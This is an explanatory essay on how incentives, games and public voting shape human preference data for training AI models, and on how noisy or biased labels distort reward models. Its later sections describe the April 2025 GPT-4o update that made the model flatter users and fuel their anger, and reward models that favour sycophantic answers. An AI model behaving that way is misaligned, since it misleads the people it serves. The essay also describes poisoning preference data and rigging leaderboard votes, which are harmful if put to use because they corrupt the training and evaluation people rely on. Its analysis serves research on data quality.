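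Defenders of peer prediction reply that older payment formulas are at fault. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) suggests that players strayed from honesty partly because the game had several equilibria, and it redesigns the payments so that every other equilibrium pays less than telling the truth. Shnayder and colleagues agree that this matters, citing simulations in which players learn from experience and honesty was much more stable when the rules made it the best-paid strategy. They add that the evidence from people is mixed. In a 2014 study by Boi Faltings and others, players did not drift into uninformative answers, perhaps because they had so many possible answers that coordinating on one was difficult, a protection that a choice between A and B lacks.

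*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) works on rules with a stronger guarantee, that honesty maximises a person's expected pay whatever strategy the others use. The framework behind it pays each person according to the mutual information between her answers and her partner's, which is how much one set of answers reveals about the other. But the model assumes that each person has one private impression of each item, so "whatever strategy" covers only different ways of reporting that impression, and doesn't cover looking at the length instead. The answers of the two honest annotators above have about 0.1 bits of mutual information per comparison, while those of two people who pick by length have a full bit.

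Shnayder and colleagues calculate that annotators have no reason to switch to such cues if honest answers to the intended question earn more than answers based on any other feature of the items could. This may well hold for questions about restaurant noise or animal photos, because the intended answer is easy to see and people agree on it. But it can't hold for a choice between two chatbot answers of different lengths, because the highest possible score is 0.50 and annotators can already earn that by judging length.

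There is little evidence from longer and more realistic work. The 2024 review criticises a 2020 experiment that paid people on Mechanical Turk for long-term forecasts, because the average error in every group was larger than a random guesser's. When forecasts are that poor, comparing the groups reveals little about which payment rule brings out the best judgement.

### Spot checks with flat pay

The usual compromise is to compare some answers with an expert's and pay for the rest by peer prediction. Luca de Alfaro and others proposed one version for student grading. Teachers check a small top layer of students, the grades those students give serve as the standard for the layer below, and so on down. In theory, if the top layer has enough reason to be honest, honesty becomes the only equilibrium for everyone.

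Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ask whether the peer prediction part of such combinations adds anything, and conclude that it makes things worse. Their alternative is to pay for a match with the expert on the answers that get checked, and a flat amount for all the others. An annotator then has no reason to care what anyone else does. She will read carefully if

chance of a check × extra reward that reading earns when checked ≥ cost of reading

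Suppose a rater values the effort of reading an item at 10 cents and earns $5 for matching the expert on a checked item. If careful readers match the expert 80% of the time and people who pick by length match 60% of the time, reading raises her average reward on a checked item by $1. If one item in ten is checked, reading earns her an extra 10 cents per item on average, which just covers her effort.

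Peer payments on the unchecked answers would raise that number. In the table above, an annotator whose partners all pick by length loses 0.40 points on each unchecked comparison if she starts to read, so the checks would have to make up for that loss as well as her effort. The paper proves that, for every peer prediction rule its authors knew of that works without advance knowledge of the answers, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as many checks as flat pay does. Flat pay also gives the stronger guarantee, since it makes honesty the best choice even if everyone else cheats.

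Wright and others described a system in 2015 that used this scheme for peer grading in a large university class, and they reported that it worked well over three years. Grades cost a university nothing to hand out, but a company that pays in dollars has to consider the total size of the rewards, which the theory leaves out.

Spot checks also work poorly when the better answer is hard to pick. If careful readers match the expert 52% of the time and guessers 50%, a $5 reward for matching earns careful readers an average of only 10 cents more per answer, even when the expert checks every one. The organiser would have to check every answer just for that gain to cover the annotator's effort.

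### Newer schemes for preference data

Several recent proposals deal specifically with preference data. The evidence for them comes from mathematics and simulation, except for the small Prolific experiment on test questions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a contract that pays the annotator a bonus if she passes enough checks with one that raises her pay steadily with the share she passes. Extra checks help less with the bonus, because they also make it easier for her to judge how little care she needs to earn it. This resembles what Ho and colleagues saw when they told proofreaders to find at least five typos. In theory, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the organiser's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus.

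That favours proportional pay, but Liu, Cai and colleagues note that the bonus gives the organiser firmer control over how careful people are. Neither team compared the contracts with real annotators. Both teams also assume that careless labels are random, and that each annotator knows the payment rule and chooses exactly the amount of care that suits her best. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan have modelled a different kind of strategic annotator, who misreports preferences to pull the trained model towards his own interests. In their scheme, the organiser gradually learns whose reports are most accurate.

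Ordinary users are harder to check than hired annotators. When ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, the company can't slip test questions into the conversation or ask for the same judgement twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than not, while people who click anywhere will choose it half the time. The chance that a user picks it is

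P(stronger) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then works out from each person's record how attentive that person probably is. The developer trains only on labels from the more attentive ones.

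Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who judged 50 comparisons each. When a user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. With μ at 0.74, a model trained on everyone's labels beat its starting version 60% of the time. Dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised this to 64%, and knowing everyone's true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, dropping users made no difference, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

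The filter may misjudge real users. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, someone who always clicks on the longer one will seem very attentive. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's plain style will seem careless, and the filter will discard her labels. Cai and Li suggest that companies could reward attentive feedback with credit points or badges. Users who wanted these rewards would then have a reason to guess which answer came from the stronger model instead of choosing the one they preferred.

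*Train the Spire* (Nanninga, Mohamed Selim and colleagues, 2026) is a game that uses a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to check players' labels. Players fight monsters with cards, each showing an image from an eye-tracking study. Dragging the right label onto a card strengthens it, and a wrong label weakens it. Nobody has labelled the 11,989 images yet, so the classifier decides what counts as right after training on six examples of each of 11 categories. Unlike older labelling games, it needs no second player or large answer key.

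The game also rewards players for agreeing with a classifier trained on 66 images. Nanninga and colleagues warn that players may learn to imitate the classifier instead of labelling honestly. A character representing the classifier adds to the temptation by congratulating players when they agree with it and expressing doubt when they don't. Players lose points for correctly labelling an image that the classifier gets wrong, even though that label could have improved the classifier.

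To address this, the researchers propose retraining the classifier on players' labels and checking each new version against another 66 images that experts have already labelled. In the first study, however, they plan to keep the classifier fixed so that all players face the same conditions. They have published the design for that study, which will compare the game with a plain labelling tool, but no results. A similar game for preference data would replace the classifier with a reward model, so players would earn points for repeating the preferences the model had already learned.

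## Preference data collected through games and public voting

Many free mobile games let players earn in-game currency by watching advertisements. *GameLabel-10K* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced some of these advertisements with a labelling task in Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game. Players saw a short description and two AI-generated images, and chose the better image. Developers use this kind of preference data to train image generators, so the experiment is a closer example of gamified alignment feedback than the tagging and counting games.

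### Choosing images for in-game currency

The researchers took descriptions from a public collection of prompts for image generators and used the Flux-Schnell model to make two images for each. For the test questions, they paired an image made from the description with one made from a completely different description, so only one answer could be right.

New players began with test questions. Those who did well saw fewer over time, while those who did badly lost access to the task and went back to watching advertisements. Players answered five questions at a time and earned currency according to their accuracy on the test questions.

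The researchers briefly allowed ties, but some players chose "tie" by default, even when one image was clearly better. They removed the option and collected several labels for some pairs instead. They also tried showing four images at once, but on a phone screen players couldn't make out details such as deformed hands.

Over three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 answers. About 6,000 of these were to test questions, which left just under 10,000 usable labels. Sixteen players supplied nearly half of the answers, and one of them labelled more than 2,000 images.

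The researchers estimate that the game lost about $8 in advertising income, or less than a tenth of a cent per usable label. The estimate leaves out their own work and any harm to the game from handing out currency, which they couldn't measure because the game's revenue fluctuated too much.

### What 83% accuracy means

The average player got 74% of the test questions right. Weak players soon lost access, so the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy. That sounds good, but a player who tapped at random would score 50%. Suppose that every answer is either attentive, and therefore right, or a coin toss. If a is the share of attentive answers, then

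accuracy = a + (1 − a) × 0.5

With an accuracy of 83%, a is 0.66, so about two-thirds of the answers were attentive and the rest, more than 3,000 of the usable labels, were random guesses. The same calculation for the average player gives only 48% attentive answers.

This is a rough estimate. Attentive players sometimes make mistakes, and the researchers noticed that many struggled with obscure celebrities, historical figures and art styles. If attentive players were right 95% of the time, the attentive share would be 73%. On the other hand, players kept their access partly through luck on the early tests, so their recorded accuracy is probably slightly too high.

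A bigger problem is that the tests were easy to recognise. A test might show a castle and a bowl of fruit, while an ordinary question showed two versions of the same castle. Because the tests determined their reward, players had a reason to take care only with those. The 66% may therefore overstate how much attention they paid to the real comparisons.

If the careless answers are random, they weaken the measured preference without reversing it. When 80% of attentive players prefer one image, 70% of all the labels will favour it. But the researchers suspect that many players didn't read the whole description. Players who look only at the images may consistently choose the more colourful one, which is a systematic error. The researchers suggest a timer to stop players from answering too soon, but they didn't record how long players took.

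The researchers had no comparison group of paid annotators and didn't train a model on the labels. The experiment shows that a game can collect preference data very cheaply, but not that the data is as good as a contractor's.

### Volunteers and voters

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, relied on volunteers and gave them a leaderboard instead of game currency. It collected one of the few open multilingual preference datasets. However, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAssistant's data as mostly English and Spanish and its annotators as unrepresentative. A leaderboard can motivate volunteers to contribute more, but it does little to add data in languages that have no volunteers.

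Public voting sites attract far more people. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking. It has also released samples of its votes, which anyone can use as preference data.

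Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in 2025. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and, in total, 82 million votes from 700 million conversations. Its income comes from selling evaluations to companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put that income at $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

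The voters receive none of this money. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the original design, cites free use of the models as an incentive to take part, and Arena still offered free access to leading models in November 2026. Voting is optional, and its immediate reward is learning the models' names. Any vote reveals them, so a curious visitor can vote without reading either answer.

Nobody knows how many visitors do this. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found no studies of how the average visitor behaves or what motivates them. The votes also come from an unusual group. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data comes from people who chose both to use the site and to vote.

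A smaller site gives some idea of how many votes are careless. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on four days of voting at an AI conference in San Francisco and online. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers, and discarded all votes from browsers that usually failed this check. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 (77%) passed. In a later round 91% passed, and voters got 161 of 167 attention checks right. The rate of careless voting evidently varies a lot even between two rounds of the same project, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for Arena.

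Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used repeated blind votes on unchanged models and found that people became harder to please. An answer that satisfied voters in 2023 might get a "both are bad" vote later. The shift matters less when voters choose between two answers, because a stricter voter can still prefer the same one.

Like Anthropic's early reward models, the preference model in *WorldPM* (2025) learned from votes on sites not designed to evaluate AI, in this case StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each question, the researchers picked two replies at random and treated the one with more net votes (up-votes minus down-votes) as the preferred answer.

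Net votes depend on how many people see a reply as well as how good it is. Suppose 1,000 people see the first reply and 6% vote for it, while 200 see a later one and 12% vote for it. The first wins 60 to 24, although its readers were half as likely to vote for it. Arena avoids this problem by showing both answers to the same person at the same time.

### Votes for style

Voters may be judging presentation as well as content. A 2024 study adjusted Arena's ranking for the length and formatting of answers, and the order of the models changed. But *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that the study couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Headings, for example, can make a long explanation easier to follow or a poor one look organised.

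*What Wins a Vote?* examines the question using about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from compar:IA, a voting site backed by the French government. The site's design resembles Arena's, but voters also see an estimate of each answer's environmental impact after giving their feedback (*compar:IA*, 2026). The estimate can't affect the vote they have just cast, but it might affect later votes if they learn to associate long answers with high energy use.

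Asking people to justify their choices might discourage them from voting on length alone. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared models playing characters in conversations and had to give a reason for every preference. The longer answer won just 51% of the time. The researchers credit their design for this, but the answers were short and the winner was on average only 14 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), so there was little difference in length to influence annotators. The required reasons may have helped, but we can't tell from this result.

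### How few votes can change a ranking

A high ranking on Arena is good publicity. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's chief scientist cited a high ranking as proof of a new model's success. The publicity gives developers and their fans a reason to cheat, and they don't need many votes to do it.

Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes on 64 models and replaced some of them with false ones. When they made 10% of the votes random, two of the three models they tracked moved five places. When they instead cast 10% of the votes for the model they wanted to promote, each of the three rose at least four places.

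Random votes may do less harm than this result suggests. The three models together appeared in under 10% of the comparisons, so chance could easily have changed their ranks. With more votes, random clicks would mostly shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, whereas votes cast to promote one model could still change it.

Other researchers found that far fewer votes could change the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could promote or demote a chosen model in an offline copy of the site. The researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, even though the voting is supposed to be blind. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites another team that changed the top rankings by adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million. It also shows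 that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the ranking.

Rankings are this fragile because the leading models have such close scores. In the first week of September 2026, according to 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a two-point lead means that voters would choose the first model 50.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes. If it won about half of its comparisons, roughly 160 extra defeats would erase its lead. The site treats such small gaps as ties, but a company may still advertise that its model is in first place.

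Developers can also gain a few points without any false votes, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of five points, luck alone will raise the highest score by about four points on average. Unless the site discards the test votes and starts again, that is a useful advantage when the top ten models are within 15 points of one another.

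In response, Arena's developers worked with the researchers behind the thousand-vote estimate on defences that, by the researchers' analysis, make cheating much more expensive. The attacks above date from 2024 and 2025, so they may not work as well on the current site.

False votes threaten Arena's ranking more than its preference data. A thousand of them would make up at most 1% of one of Arena's public samples of 100,000 or more votes, even if all of them ended up in it. Honest voters' shared taste for long or heavily formatted answers could affect far more of the labels.

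### Credits for choosing

Yupp paid its users for their choices. Like Arena, it showed answers from several models side by side and asked which was best. A prompt normally cost 50 credits, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, and users earned credits by giving feedback. *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, in Tom's Guide, describes a digital scratch card that usually revealed between 0 and 250 credits after each round. A thousand credits were worth $1, and users could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month.

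A round therefore earned at most 200 credits, or 20 cents, after the cost of the prompt. Someone who spent three minutes reading the answers could make at most $4 an hour. Someone who clicked after 30 seconds could reach the $10 daily limit in 25 minutes. Most scratch cards presumably paid less, but the person who clicked after 30 seconds would still earn six times as much per hour until reaching the limit.

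Users could also explain their choice by selecting reasons such as clarity, depth or factual accuracy. To the Tom's Guide reviewer, selecting more reasons seemed to earn more credits, though this was one person's impression and the reward looked partly random. If the impression was right, users had an incentive to select "factual accuracy" even when they hadn't checked any facts. Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, says that better feedback earned more, but neither source explains how Yupp could tell whether feedback was good or just plentiful.

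Yupp recorded each choice on a blockchain with a digital signature. The signature can prove which account made the choice, but not that the account's owner read the answers.

Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs but hadn't found enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Failory adds that labs were moving towards data labelled by experts. The closure suggests that buyers had lost interest in quick judgements from the general public, but it is weak evidence about how good Yupp's labels were.

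### Whether people have a preference to report

Even someone who reads both answers carefully may have no real preference between them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contains many non-attitudes, as well as what they call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A model trained on either may learn the effects of a question's wording or a rater's passing mood.

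The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. One of them, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot answers and includes 683 cases where someone rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. The overall rate of 20% is a better guide to the data as a whole, because the high median comes from people with relatively few repeated items, perhaps one or two each. There were only 136 inconsistencies among the 683 pairs, so the half of annotators who were inconsistent at least 56% of the time can have supplied at most about 240 pairs.

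The researchers then looked at 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical both times. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 points and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Since the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that most ratings in PRISM lack a preference.

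In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. A less worrying explanation is that the link between consistency and severity could partly be a result of the scale. Someone who gives almost every prompt 100 will look very consistent because the scale has no room for variation at the top. The researchers leave open whether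 removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Choices between two answers may be steadier than scores. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next still prefers the first. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on.

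Their argument is strongest for close calls and questions about values. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge essays on open-ended questions, such as how to improve education. The students had clear guidelines and as much time as they wanted, yet their agreement was close to chance on many comparisons. They may have had no stable views, or they may have had stable views that differed. Only asking the same students again could distinguish these explanations.

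### Whether fast play makes it worse

Ghafouri and colleagues mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but didn't test this. Time pressure probably does more harm with text than with images, as Bennett and colleagues suggested. A player who has ten seconds to compare two 500-word answers has to judge them by length, layout and perhaps the first sentence.

Forcing players to choose adds to the problem. Of the 1,291 votes that passed RSI Arena's checks, 288 (22%) were for "tie" or "both are bad". GameLabel-10K's players could choose neither, so those with no preference had to make one up or tap at random. The researchers had removed ties because players used them to avoid the work. When a game rewards speed, it is hard to tell whether a player who votes for a tie has no preference or is avoiding the comparison.

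An organiser could test the effect of speed on consistency by giving two groups the same comparisons twice, with only one group playing against a clock. Players could look consistent just by always picking the longer answer, so the comparisons would have to include pairs of equal length and pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

### What careful paid work looks like

Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from 2025, came from a well-funded project that did not use a game. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform.

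| | *GameLabel-10K* | Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 188 players of one game | 3,603 paid people in five countries |
| Task | Choose between two images | Choose among four chatbot answers |
| Size | Just under 10,000 labels | 233,319 comparisons |
| Reward | Game currency for accuracy on tests | $28–90 an hour |
| Checks | Test questions | Training, attention tests and audits of written explanations |
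| Written reasons | None | For 44% of comparisons |

If Community Alignment's annotators made 20 comparisons an hour, each comparison would have cost between $1.40 and $4.50, well over a thousand times as much as a label from the game. This is not a fair price comparison, because the paid annotators also wrote prompts and explanations. The figures also do not show that the paid labels were more accurate.

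Community Alignment's annotators shared the work much more evenly, however. They made an average of 65 comparisons each, and the median was 67. If a few enthusiasts had done most of the work, as in the game, the average would have been far above the median. More than 2,500 prompts also have labels from at least ten people, so researchers can see where annotators disagree instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's.

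Zhang and colleagues also changed the answers that people had to choose from. They had asked 15,000 people in the same five countries which answers they preferred to everyday questions, then compared the results with answers from 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of the people. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, only 15% of the time. Even careful annotators who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

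The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In Community Alignment, this method produced three of the four opening answers. A game could also use it at little extra cost. GameLabel-10K's players chose between two images that the same model had made from the same description, so even an attentive player may often have seen little difference between them.

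## What faulty labels do to the trained model

Roughly a third of the answers in GameLabel-10K were probably guesses. How much these guesses would harm a model trained on the dataset depends on whether the inattentive players tapped at random or favoured one kind of picture.

### The same number of errors, opposite results

Let p be the share of attentive annotators who prefer an answer, and g the share of all labels that are coin flips. The answer's share of the labels is then

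observed share = (1 − g) × p + g / 2

Suppose 55% of attentive annotators prefer a short answer to a longer one. If 34% of the labels are coin flips, the short answer gets 53.3% of all the labels (0.66 × 0.55 + 0.17). Its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 3.3, but it is still ahead.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the organiser needs about 1/(1 − g)² times as many, or 2.3 times as many when g is 0.34. An organiser who needed 400 labels to be fairly sure of the 5-point lead now needs about 920, and can easily afford the extra labels at the game's prices.

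If the same careless 34% of annotators instead pick the longer answer 80% of the time, while attentive annotators still pick it 45% of the time, the longer answer gets 57% of the labels (0.66 × 0.45 + 0.34 × 0.80), and the preference is reversed. Collecting a million labels would give the same 57%. At these rates, one careless annotator in seven is enough to produce a tie.

The reversal happens only when the comparison is close. If attentive annotators picked the longer answer only 20% of the time, it would get 40% of the labels, which is still a minority.

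Training can turn a small lean in the labels into a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF. For two answers, it amounts to

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / penalty weight)

The odds are the chance that the model writes the short answer divided by the chance that it writes the long one. The score gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, and the penalty weight is how strongly RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. The table applies this to the example, assuming that the starting model writes the two answers equally often and that the penalty weight is 0.1.

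| Labels | Share for the short answer | Score gap | How often the trained model writes the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 55% | 0.20 for the short answer | 88% |
| 34% coin flips | 53% | 0.13 for the short answer | 79% |
| 34% lean towards length | 43% | 0.28 for the long answer | 6% |

Real training rarely reaches this ideal, and a reward model learns from many different comparisons at once, so the exact percentages won't carry over. Still, the coin-flip labels slightly reduced the improvement, while the same number of biased labels trained the model to do the opposite of what attentive annotators wanted.

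### Random errors in real preference data

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 preference data, then trained two reward models, one about 23 times the size of the other. Guessing at random on 34% of comparisons does the same damage as swapping 17% of them, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

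Swapping 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. But swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test comparisons by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

By the formula above, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight, so the developer can compensate for smaller gaps by lowering the weight. But some of the model's verdicts changed too. The model trained with 10% of labels swapped and the one trained on the original labels gave different verdicts on about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of verdicts must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

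Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, because such labels carry no information about which answer people preferred. Yet this model's scores still tended to rise with answer length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels, although Wu used a different measure of correlation for each. Random labels may therefore give a reward model a bias that the annotators did not have.

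The damage also depends on which comparisons contain the errors. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. Hurried players are most likely to guess on close calls, so timed games are likely to produce the more harmful errors. Guessing would still do less damage than Wu's swaps.

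*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences instead of simple choices. Accuracy on a standard test was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random, and 75.7% when half were. With a third of them random, accuracy would presumably have been five or six points lower than with the original labels. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%, close to chance.

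Earlier studies seem to disagree about how much random errors matter, but they measured different things. Wu cites 2024 work by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models tolerated up to 30–40% flipped labels. In another 2024 study, by Gao, Alon and Metzler, 10% more flipped labels could cut the final model's win rate by 30%. Wu's results show that a reward model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its scores become much less useful.

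### Errors that lean one way

Far fewer errors are enough to affect the trained model if they all favour the same feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all answers containing lists from a preference dataset, then added a few comparisons in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. They tested the resulting reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they contained a list.

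The model preferred the list 51% of the time before the additions. Adding 0.14%, at most about 100 comparisons, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had removed every comparison in which a list lost. In an ordinary dataset, those comparisons would weaken the model's preference for lists.

The researchers then trained language models with these reward models. Offline DPO, which works from a fixed set of comparisons, made lists and bold text more common than in the starting model. Methods that keep scoring the model's newest answers made both more common still. The researchers argue that this happens because adding a list is easier than improving the content, so it raises the score faster.

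*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in data that nobody had tampered with. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on the full dataset apparently turned this slight preference into a strong one. They disagreed with most human judges on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon.

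Lists were less of a problem. The reward models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data. But human judges also liked the lists in the test pairs and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of those pairs, so some of the apparent format bias is a real preference.

A systematic error can also do little harm. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the ratings systematically instead of replacing them with random ones, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, perhaps because the shifts left most answers in the same order.

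Research on automatic checkers, the programs that mark a model's answers to maths and coding problems, supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when trained without errors. In another, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicts what happens in training.

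Random errors aren't always safe here, since another model in Gupta and Joshi's survey collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. The comparison with human feedback is imperfect because these checkers grade tasks that have correct answers. A reward model could still have the same weakness if annotators often reward something that a language model can easily produce.

Deliberately false labels, including those from paid workers, can also mislead training, but the studies cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) differ on how many it takes.

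### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour involved ordinary users of ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

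By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

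ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

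OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the thumbs ratings caused. An invented example shows how adding such a signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher by 0.14 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02.

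Every user in this example could have been careful. A person may read an answer closely, enjoy being told that an angry email is justified, and sincerely press thumbs-up. The label correctly records what the person liked at that moment. OpenAI's mistake was to give such labels too much influence over what the model should do. Users who pressed buttons at random would have added noise to the labels without pushing the model towards flattery. Attention checks would have removed those users and kept the sincere votes for flattering answers.

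The checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers, and how they used the service. The results were good, as expected for a model trained to earn thumbs-up. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

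OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In its first account, it said it would change how it collected feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change addresses the cause more directly, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click.

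The model earned rewards when its answers pleased voters, just as people do on question-and-answer sites. This wasn't gamification in the usual sense, because nobody earned points for pressing thumbs-up.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour sycophantic answers. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. For 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Training on human feedback can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if the reward model scores corrections higher.

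They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake in it. They haven't tested this, but if true, it would affect ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and most public voting sites. Lambert points out that having someone else judge the answers would hold up a long conversation, because the next message depends on which answer that person chooses.

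### Removing or discounting suspect labels

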